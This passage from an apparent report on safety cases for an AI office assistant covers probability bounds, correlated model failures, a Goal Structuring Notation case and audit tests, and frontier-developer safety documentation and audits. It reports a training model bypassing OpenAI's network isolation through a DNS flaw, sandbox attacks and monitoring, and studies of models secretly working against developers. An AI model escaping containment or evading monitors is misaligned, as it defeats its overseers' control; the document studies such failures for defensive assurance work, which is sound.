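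Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the three layers meet their guarantees, and F_U, F_O and F_F the events that they fail. Bensalem and colleagues give four expressions for the probability that all three guarantees hold. The values below use their illustrative rates for a care-home robot, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, as invented rates for the assistant.

| Name | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
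| B1 | max(0, p_U + p_O + p_F − 2) | 0.770 |
| B2 | B1 plus the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together | 0.830 |
| B3 | 1 − P(F_U or F_O or F_F) | 0.826 |
| B4 | p_U × P(O holds, given U) × P(F holds, given U and O) | 0.857 |

B1 is the sum rule from the start of this section, written in terms of success. It needs only the three separate rates and holds however the layers depend on each other. B3 and B4 are exact, but B3 requires the probability of every combination of failures, and B4 requires each layer's success rate in runs that passed the earlier layers.

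Bensalem and colleagues present B2 as a lower bound, but with their own figures it gives 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826. B2 adds back too much when all three layers fail together. Their assumed rate for this is 0.4% of runs, which is exactly the difference. A valid lower bound adds back only two of the three pairs, which at their rate of 2% for each pair gives 0.770 + 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.810.

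The values for B3 and B4 also differ, although two exact expressions for the same system must agree. They differ because the conditional rates the example uses for B4, 0.94 and 0.96, do not match the failure overlaps it uses for B3. The example therefore describes two different hypothetical systems, and the gap between 0.826 and 0.857 does not show that B4 gives a better guarantee.

B4 is still the most useful form for combining a proof with measurements. If the functional layer is a proved gate, and the earlier layers guarantee everything the proof assumes, the gate's factor is 1. If the guarantees leave out some assumptions, and there is a 2% chance that at least one of those is false, the factor is at least 0.98. The result is at least 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.875. The engineers must estimate the 0.94 from runs that passed the first layer, because the overall rate of 0.90 includes runs that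 the first layer would have stopped.

A strong layer cannot make up for a weak one in such a chain. If p_O falls from 0.90 to 0.75, B1 falls from 0.77 to 0.62, and raising the other two rates to 0.99 then raises B1 only to 0.73. Bensalem and colleagues describe their expressions as targets for certification and concede that nobody can yet reliably estimate all the inputs for language-model agents.

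*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives four conditions for connecting two agents' contracts. The first agent's output must have the type that the second expects. The first agent's guarantee, together with the condition on the handoff, must imply the second agent's assumption. The second agent's policy must not prohibit anything that the first agent's policy allows. After recovering from an error, the first agent must still leave the second in a state it can accept. These four conditions are enough if both agents always keep their contracts. Multiplying the agents' success rates also requires that, given a good handoff, the second agent's success does not depend on what happened inside the first.

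A company can often avoid the formulas by running the whole chain and counting the runs in which every stage succeeds. If it cannot do that, B1 may be too weak to help. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the bound is zero for four stages that each succeed 75% of the time. Assuming the stages are independent would give about 32%, but the company would need to establish that independence first.

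Their alternative is to measure how often groups of stages succeed together, then calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. In one four-stage dataset, the success rates of single stages and pairs guaranteed an overall rate of at least 24.6%. Adding the rates for groups of three raised that minimum to 41.2%.

They warn against fitting a standard statistical model of dependence instead. In their example, each of three stages succeeds 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The standard model puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2%, but another pattern of dependence with the same single and pair rates gives 33.0%. With more data on single stages and pairs, the engineers would become more confident in 39.2% but still couldn't detect the error.

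### When parts fail together

Language models often make the same mistakes, and the effect on a safety case depends on how the parts are connected. For two parts with success rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both work) = p₁p₂ + κ

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + κ

where κ (kappa) is the covariance, which is positive if the parts tend to succeed and fail together. A positive κ makes the independence calculation pessimistic when both parts have to work, and dangerously optimistic when one working part is enough.

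Suppose two parts each fail in 5% of runs, and both fail in 90% of the runs in which either fails. If a task needs both to work, it succeeds in 94.7% of runs, compared with the 90.3% calculated by assuming independence. If the parts are two checkers, either of which can stop a bad summary, 4.7% of bad summaries get past both, about 19 times the 0.25% calculated by assuming independence.

The overlap of 90% comes from an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which one agent handed its work to another across 18,000 tasks. When both agents used the same model, mistral-small-24b, they both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. If each agent failed independently 39% of the time, a rate the researchers report for agents sharing a model, the overlap would be about 24%. Some of the overlap may be mistakes the first agent passed to the second. But using a different model for the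 second agent reduced the association between their failures significantly, so shared weaknesses also contribute.

Choosing different models from different vendors brought no significant further reduction over choosing different models from the same vendor. The researchers had predicted that it would, and they report that the prediction failed. They also registered their main test in advance and scored the results with fixed rules instead of a model, which makes this preprint more believable than most small experiments. The overlap may still be much larger or smaller for summaries or payments.

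Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that a model from a second vendor will make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. These models are now old, but the result shows that a buyer cannot assume that models from different suppliers err independently.

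A vote among models can even be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A company that counted 15 agreeing models as 15 independent checks would greatly overstate the safety of its system.

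Uncertainty about a shared failure rate has a similar effect even if the failures are independent given that rate. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017) compares independent components with components that share an unknown success rate. Suppose engineers expect this rate to be 90% and describe their uncertainty with a Beta(9, 1) distribution. The probability that two components both work is then 81.8%, compared with 81% for independent components. By the same calculation, the probability that both fail is 1.8% instead of 1%.

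Bensalem and colleagues correctly note that assuming independence is pessimistic for their three layers, because all three guarantees have to hold. They also warn that the true risk to the system increases as more failures overlap, even while B2 improves. But if each layer's failure rate is fixed, more overlap between pairs of layers generally means fewer runs with any failure. More overlap does increase the chance that several layers fail together, which matters if one layer is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

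### Are probabilities the right target for whole systems?

Bensalem and colleagues accept that a yes-or-no guarantee is preferable where engineers can achieve one, but argue for aiming at probabilistic contracts for whole systems. One reason they give is that a language model behaves randomly, which they say makes a yes-or-no certificate for the system ill-defined. The assistant's payment limit is a counterexample, because it holds whatever the model happens to output. The model's randomness rules out a yes-or-no guarantee only for properties that depend on the model's choices.

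They also argue that the environment is uncertain, because sensors are noisy and a system often has an incomplete view of its surroundings. This argument is strong when applied to a care-home robot, which has to estimate where people are standing, but weaker for a payment gate that receives an exact amount. The gate's uncertainty is about whether the proof's assumptions are true, and q expresses it. Engineers reduce q mainly by inspecting and attacking the system, because a long record of ordinary runs may never trigger a flaw.

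Dantas and colleagues recommend stating safety properties for agents with random behaviour as probabilities. They suggest, for instance, requiring that the chance of data access without prior authentication be below 0.01. But a monitor can enforce authentication before data access for every model output, because this is a rule about the order of tool calls. A company that set a 1% target instead would accept failures that a few lines of software could prevent. Only one of the 38 studies in their review, ProbGuard, takes a probabilistic approach to safety, so there is little evidence of how well such targets work for agents.

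The case for probabilities is much stronger when the claim covers everything the assistant does. "The assistant causes no serious harm" depends on accurate summaries and correct recipients as well as payment limits, and no gate can guarantee all of these. A yes-or-no answer would therefore have to be no, and the directors still wouldn't know whether harm is likely. They need a probability for the complete system, which the engineers should calculate from yes-or-no guarantees wherever they have them. The engineers should also report the €500 ceiling separately, because the directors can't work out from a probability of harm how much the company could lose.

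## Writing the argument for an auditor and keeping it valid

The directors can question the engineers in person. An auditor sent by an insurer, a customer or a regulator arrives later and must check whether the claims still hold using only the documents and the running system. This is hard with a long report, because the support for one claim may depend on an assumption forty pages away, so safety engineers often lay the argument out as a tree.

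### The assistant's case in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly set out in a 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of York, gives each part of an argument a type. A goal is a claim to establish, and a strategy explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. Each finished branch ends in evidence, a reference to something an auditor can inspect, such as a test log. Context defines the terms in a goal, and an assumption is a statement the argument relies on without supporting it. "Undeveloped" marks a goal that nobody has argued for yet. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft used safety cases in this notation.

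GSN diagrams use boxes and arrows, but an indented outline can carry the same content. Unlike GSN, the outline below gives evidence for each assumption, because many of the known failures began with a false assumption. The test results are invented, and each measured bound is stated at 95% confidence.

- **Goal 0:** The assistant (model M₀, prompt 14, scaffold 3.2) is acceptably safe for the company's email, calendar and supplier payments.
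  - Context: "acceptably safe" means that wrong payments cost at most €500 a day and at most 2% of ordinary runs contain a serious failure.
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard in turn, then add the measured rates.
  - **Goal 1:** Wrong payments do limited damage.
    - Strategy: prove a ceiling on the loss and measure how often losses occur.
    - Goal 1.1 (proved): Whatever the model outputs, each payment is at most €100, a day's payments total at most €500, and every payment goes to a registered payee for an approved invoice.
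      - Evidence: the proof by induction, with a fingerprint of the scaffold files it covers.
      - Assumption: only the payment gate can reach the bank. Evidence: a search for every program that holds the bank password.
      - Assumption: the gate and the bank read every amount the same way. Evidence: tests with unusual number formats.
      - Assumption: the assistant cannot change the supplier register or record an approval. Evidence: a list of its access rights.
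    - Goal 1.2 (measured): M₀ requests a payment that the company does not owe in at most 0.3% of ordinary runs.
      - Evidence: no failures in 1,000 replayed requests.
      - Exclusion: no rate under attack. For attacks, the case relies on the ceiling.
  - **Goal 2:** Confidential data does not reach the wrong person.
    - Strategy: prove who may receive data and measure whether the model chooses the right person among them.
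    - Goal 2.1 (proved): Whatever the model outputs, each recipient of an argument may read everything that went into it.
      - Evidence: the proof by cases over queries, tool calls and final replies.
      - Assumption: labels are right at the source. Evidence: test emails from outside accounts and a sample of stored labels.
      - Assumption: each tool reads and writes only what it declares. Evidence: code review and the mail server's records.
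      - Exclusion: leaks through timing or the choice of action.
    - Goal 2.2 (measured): M₀ messages a permitted person whom the user did not mean in at most 0.8% of ordinary runs, and attackers with 100 emails per scenario cause this in at most 3.2% of scenarios.
      - Evidence: 3 failures in 1,000 replayed requests, and 2 breaches in 200 attack scenarios.
  - **Goal 3:** Summaries do not mislead the manager.
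    - No proved branch: no fixed rule can compare a summary with the emails.
    - Goal 3.1 (measured): M₀ writes a misleading summary in at most 0.9% of ordinary runs.
      - Evidence: people read 1,000 summaries and found 4 misleading ones.
  - **Goal 4:** Several assistants running together stay within the company's limits. Undeveloped.

The three measured rates add up to 2.0%, with 85% confidence in the total, so the case just meets its target for ordinary runs. But it is still incomplete because no one has argued for goal 4. Until someone does, the auditor should accept goal 0 only for a company that runs a single assistant, and the context should state this limit.

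Every measured goal also names the model, M₀, but Goals 1.1 and 2.1 do not, because they would read the same with any other model. If the engineers cannot write a "proved" goal without naming the model, they have put the goal in the wrong branch.

### Testing the proved branch

The auditor first rechecks the proof against the running code. If software checked the proof, she runs that software again on the deployed files and compares their fingerprint with the one in the safety case. She should also deliberately break a rule, for instance by raising the cap in a copy of the gate to €1,000, and confirm that the checker now rejects the proof. If it accepts the broken copy, it isn't checking that rule. If people wrote the proof by hand, she looks for any step that relies on the model's output and any tool missing from the proof's cases.

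She then replaces the model with a stub, a short program that returns prepared tool calls. The stub stands in for the hostile model from the sorting test and takes almost no compute to run.

| The stub's request | Correct response | What a wrong response would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Five approved invoices of €100 each | Pay all five | The gate blocks ordinary work |
| A sixth payment, of €0.01 | Refuse | The gate loses count of the day's total |
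| Minus €400 | Refuse | A negative payment makes room for more spending |
| An amount written as "1.000" or "1e3" | Refuse | The gate and the bank may read it differently |
| Two payments of €50 at the same instant, with €450 already spent | Pay one | Both checks read the total before either updates it |
| A registered supplier's name with one digit of the account number changed | Refuse | The gate compares names instead of accounts |
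| The salary list, encrypted, sent to a permitted supplier | Refuse | The label was lost when the text changed |

The stub should also make the worst calls that the rules permit. Goal 1.1 requires an approved invoice but doesn't limit how often the assistant can pay it. The stub can pay one approved invoice of €100 five times just before midnight and five times just after, so the supplier receives €1,000 for a €100 bill within minutes without the stub breaking any rule. The proof is still sound, but Goal 1.1 is too weak. The engineers can fix it by making each approval valid for one payment of a stated amount. They would also have to decide whether "a day" should mean any period of 24 hours.

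These tests do not replace the proof, but they give evidence that the running gate behaves like the gate in it.

The auditor looks for actions that bypassed the gate by starting from the harm and working backwards. She matches each payment on the bank's statement to a record in the gate's log. A payment with no matching record went out by another route. She can check messages the same way, using the mail server's log. These comparisons cover every payment and message in the period, but they can't reveal a bypass that nobody has used yet, so she still needs to search for programs and accounts that could make payments or send messages.

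The auditor needs to check the labels on a sample of items. Suppose she draws 300 stored items labelled as trusted, traces who could have written each, and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, at most 1% of the trusted items are mislabelled, at 95% confidence. But an attacker needs only one field that strangers can write to, and will use it every time, so she should also list the fields and try to write to each one from an outside account.

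### Testing the measured branch

The auditor cannot expect to reproduce a failure rate exactly, but she can rerun part of the test and check whether the new result is plausible. If the assistant really messages the wrong person in 0.8% of runs, a rerun of 200 requests would produce six or more failures only about 0.6% of the time, so six failures would be strong grounds for rejecting goal 2.2. A rerun with no failures would be much weaker evidence, because that result is compatible with a rate as high as 1.5%.

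The auditor should choose the test requests herself and include some that arrived after the original test. If the engineers adjusted the prompt until the assistant passed their 1,000 requests, it may do worse on this month's requests than on those.

Next she compares the model version in the test log with the one in the production log. Many providers offer a general name that always points to their newest release, and a company that uses that name can change models without noticing. The prompt, the sampling settings and any filters the provider applies must also match.

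For the attack figure, the auditor asks what the testers knew, how skilled they were and how many attempts they made, and compares this with what a real attacker could do. If the scaffold passes on at most 20 emails a day from unknown senders, 100 attempts correspond to five days of attack. The 3.2% figure can't be used to judge the risk from an attacker who sends 600 emails over a month. She can also give her own testers the same budget, and a much higher breach rate would suggest that the company's testers were weak.

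The judge for each goal needs its own test. For goal 2.2, the judge is a program that compares two addresses, so a few known cases are enough to test it. For goal 3.1, she tests the readers with planted mistakes. If they catch 80% of these, there were probably about five misleading summaries, not just the four they found, so the bound of 0.9% is too low. She should also check that the readers did not know which model they were judging or what result the company hoped for.

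### What each change invalidates

Feakins and colleagues stress that safety engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Kelly called a case that nobody opens after approval "safety case shelf-ware". For an agent, splitting the case into branches reduces the work of maintaining it, because most changes affect only part of the case.

| Change | Proofs | Assumptions to check again | Measured rates |
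|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Stand | Isolation software and the gate's input handling, which a more capable model may be able to exploit | All void |
| Changed prompt | Stand | The prompt's label, if it now contains confidential text | All void |
| New tool | Need a new case for the tool | What the tool reads and writes, and whether it offers another way to send or pay | All void, because the model has a new choice at every step |
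| Edited policy | Any claim that depends on the edited rule needs a new proof | Whether the new rule says what the company means | Void, because blocking or allowing a call changes what the model does next |
| New data source | Stand | Who can write to the source, and how the scaffold labels it | Void for requests that use it, and attackers have a new way in |
| Hosted connector altered by its provider | Stand | That the connector does only what it declares | Void if its description or results changed, because the model reads both |

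The hosted connector is the hardest to manage, because the provider makes the changes and may not announce them. The scaffold can save the connector's description each day and stop using the connector when the description changes. This check would miss a change to the provider's code that leaves the description the same. The company can reduce that risk by having the contract require notice of changes and by replaying a few known requests every night.

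A new model can force a company to recheck its isolation. OpenAI faced this in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. After the break-in, it had also paused research workloads in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and it assessed each one before letting it resume. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers moved them to better isolated environments. For the office assistant, the equivalent would be to keep the old model until testers have attacked the scaffold with the new one.

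Each training update changes the model, so a rate measured during training soon goes out of date. In line with this, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is less certain, and giving more weight to alignment and system-level controls once the model has broader access.

An assumption can also turn out to be false when nothing has changed. On 20 September, a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network isolation by exploiting a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also describes a control that stops further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs the models,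 so it does not depend on each research job to shut itself down. The assistant's case should name who can stop payments when an assumption fails, and the stop should likewise work at the gate or the bank, without relying on the assistant.

The expensive parts of retesting are the people who read summaries and the testers who invent attacks. Replaying 1,000 requests costs only about $39 to $63 in model calls, at the 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task that Kolluri and colleagues measured for Prudentia. A company that edits its prompt every week can save money by releasing the edits together once a month.

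### Signs of a badly drawn split

An auditor can often tell from the wording that the engineers have sorted their claims badly. They may write "the assistant is guaranteed never to leak data" without stating any assumptions, or "the assistant is 99.7% accurate" without naming the model version. Nobody could then tell when either claim had expired.

An auditor can find some mistakes only by following a branch down to its evidence. A goal presented as proved may rest on a language model that filters confidential text, or a low attempt rate may have been calculated from payments recorded behind a working gate. A year without excessive payments can also be used twice in one case, as support for the gate's assumptions and as evidence of a low failure rate for the model. The combined figure then appears to have two independent sources when it has only one.

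Engineers can also be too cautious and measure what they could prove. If a safety case cites 10,000 runs in which the assistant never paid more than €100, the auditor should ask why no gate enforces that limit.

Another warning sign is a goal with evidence directly beneath it and no reasoning in between. Feakins and colleagues find this in a published template about cyberattacks, which supports the claim that a system "poses no risk" of novel attacks with evidence alone. If the model fails a set of tests, that may show it could not carry out those attacks in that setting. Someone still has to argue that the tests cover the attacks that matter, and an auditor is most likely to find a mistake in that step.

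### Safety cases for frontier models

The criticism of that template is part of a wider complaint. Since 2024, researchers and leading developers have proposed safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues argue that these proposals take the name from safety engineering but leave out most of the method. They list 13 examples and note that none of the cited research on these safety cases had been formally peer reviewed.

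The main objection from Feakins and colleagues is that frontier safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. In aviation, the safety argument rests on decisions that engineers made throughout the aircraft's design, and test flights are only one part of it. Feakins and colleagues also find the choice of hazards inconsistent. Some authors count only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which makes it unclear whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard before it causes harm on that scale. Developers also have no industry standard from which to derive detailed safety requirements. That may change, since thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

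Feakins and colleagues illustrate what they want with a GSN tree for a frontier model. The tree addresses two hazardous events: a model deceiving its developers, and a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The tree is useful as a pattern, but its evidence comes from published research instead of tests on one system, so it could not justify releasing any particular model. They also expect formal proof to be difficult for large neural networks, but that is no obstacle to goals 1.1 and 2.1.

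Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that arguing for safety harms a developer's own judgement and that companies should focus on collecting evidence of risk. They reply that a proper safety case collects such evidence from the beginning. A good one does, but the people who write the case usually want the system approved, so the danger Greenblatt describes remains unless someone has the job of arguing against them.

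OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, partly answers both criticisms. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

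The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three technical parts of the proposed documentation. For alignment training, developers clean the training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and track how often models recognise a test. For containment, they repeatedly attack the sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run, attack every service the model could access, and store records of the model's activity where nobody can alter them. For monitoring, they run detectors that catch as much misbehaviour as possible and send urgent alerts to a person on call. If nobody responds in time, the run pauses automatically.

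These parts do not divide cleanly between the two branches. Alignment training belongs in the measured branch. Containment resembles the proved branch, but OpenAI's evidence for it consists of failed attacks, which are weaker evidence for a stronger model. Monitoring needs to be split between the branches. "An unanswered alert pauses the run" can hold for any model output if the model cannot reach the pause mechanism, but "the monitor raises an alert when the model misbehaves" depends on how well the detectors recognise misbehaviour, which has to be measured.

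卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team looks for holes in the safety case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI's guidelines also call for a prepared plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. The dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI, which limits their independence, but a company with an office assistant could adopt the dissent report with a few days' work.

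The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how the company or its customers use the finished model. Feakins and colleagues complained that earlier frontier safety cases covered use but left out training. OpenAI's November document describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews narrow the gap between training and use if they draw on one continuous safety case.

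### What outside auditors can see

For the proved branch of the assistant's case, an auditor needs the scaffold's code and policies, a working copy in which she can replace the model with a stub, a list of every account and password, and the records of the bank and the mail server. She needs nothing from the model's developer. For the measured branch, she needs the original test cases, complete records of the runs (including any that the engineers discarded), the judge's instructions and a way to run the same model version. The company can provide nearly all of this itself, but it needs the provider's permission to show her the code of a hosted connector.

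Auditors of frontier developers depend much more on the developer's goodwill. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
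| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. Transluce will also see safety case documents. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

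thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors have no access to the company's Slack and can talk to only some of its staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed go further and argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR wanted.

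Nearly all of this work concerns the measured branch. The four assessors study how models behave and whether monitors and tests would reveal misbehaviour. None has the job of checking whether the network isolation works as OpenAI describes, although an isolation failure in September stopped training for 11 days. According to thezvi, none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures either.

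The EU's Digital Services Act gives the auditors of large online platforms a stronger position. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditors' questions. The auditors must not, in the previous 12 months, have sold them other services related to the audited matters. The duty concerns the platforms' obligations under the act, so it does not apply to a small company's office assistant. The company can still put the same terms into its contract with the auditor, and add the right to run the stub against the scaffold without warning.
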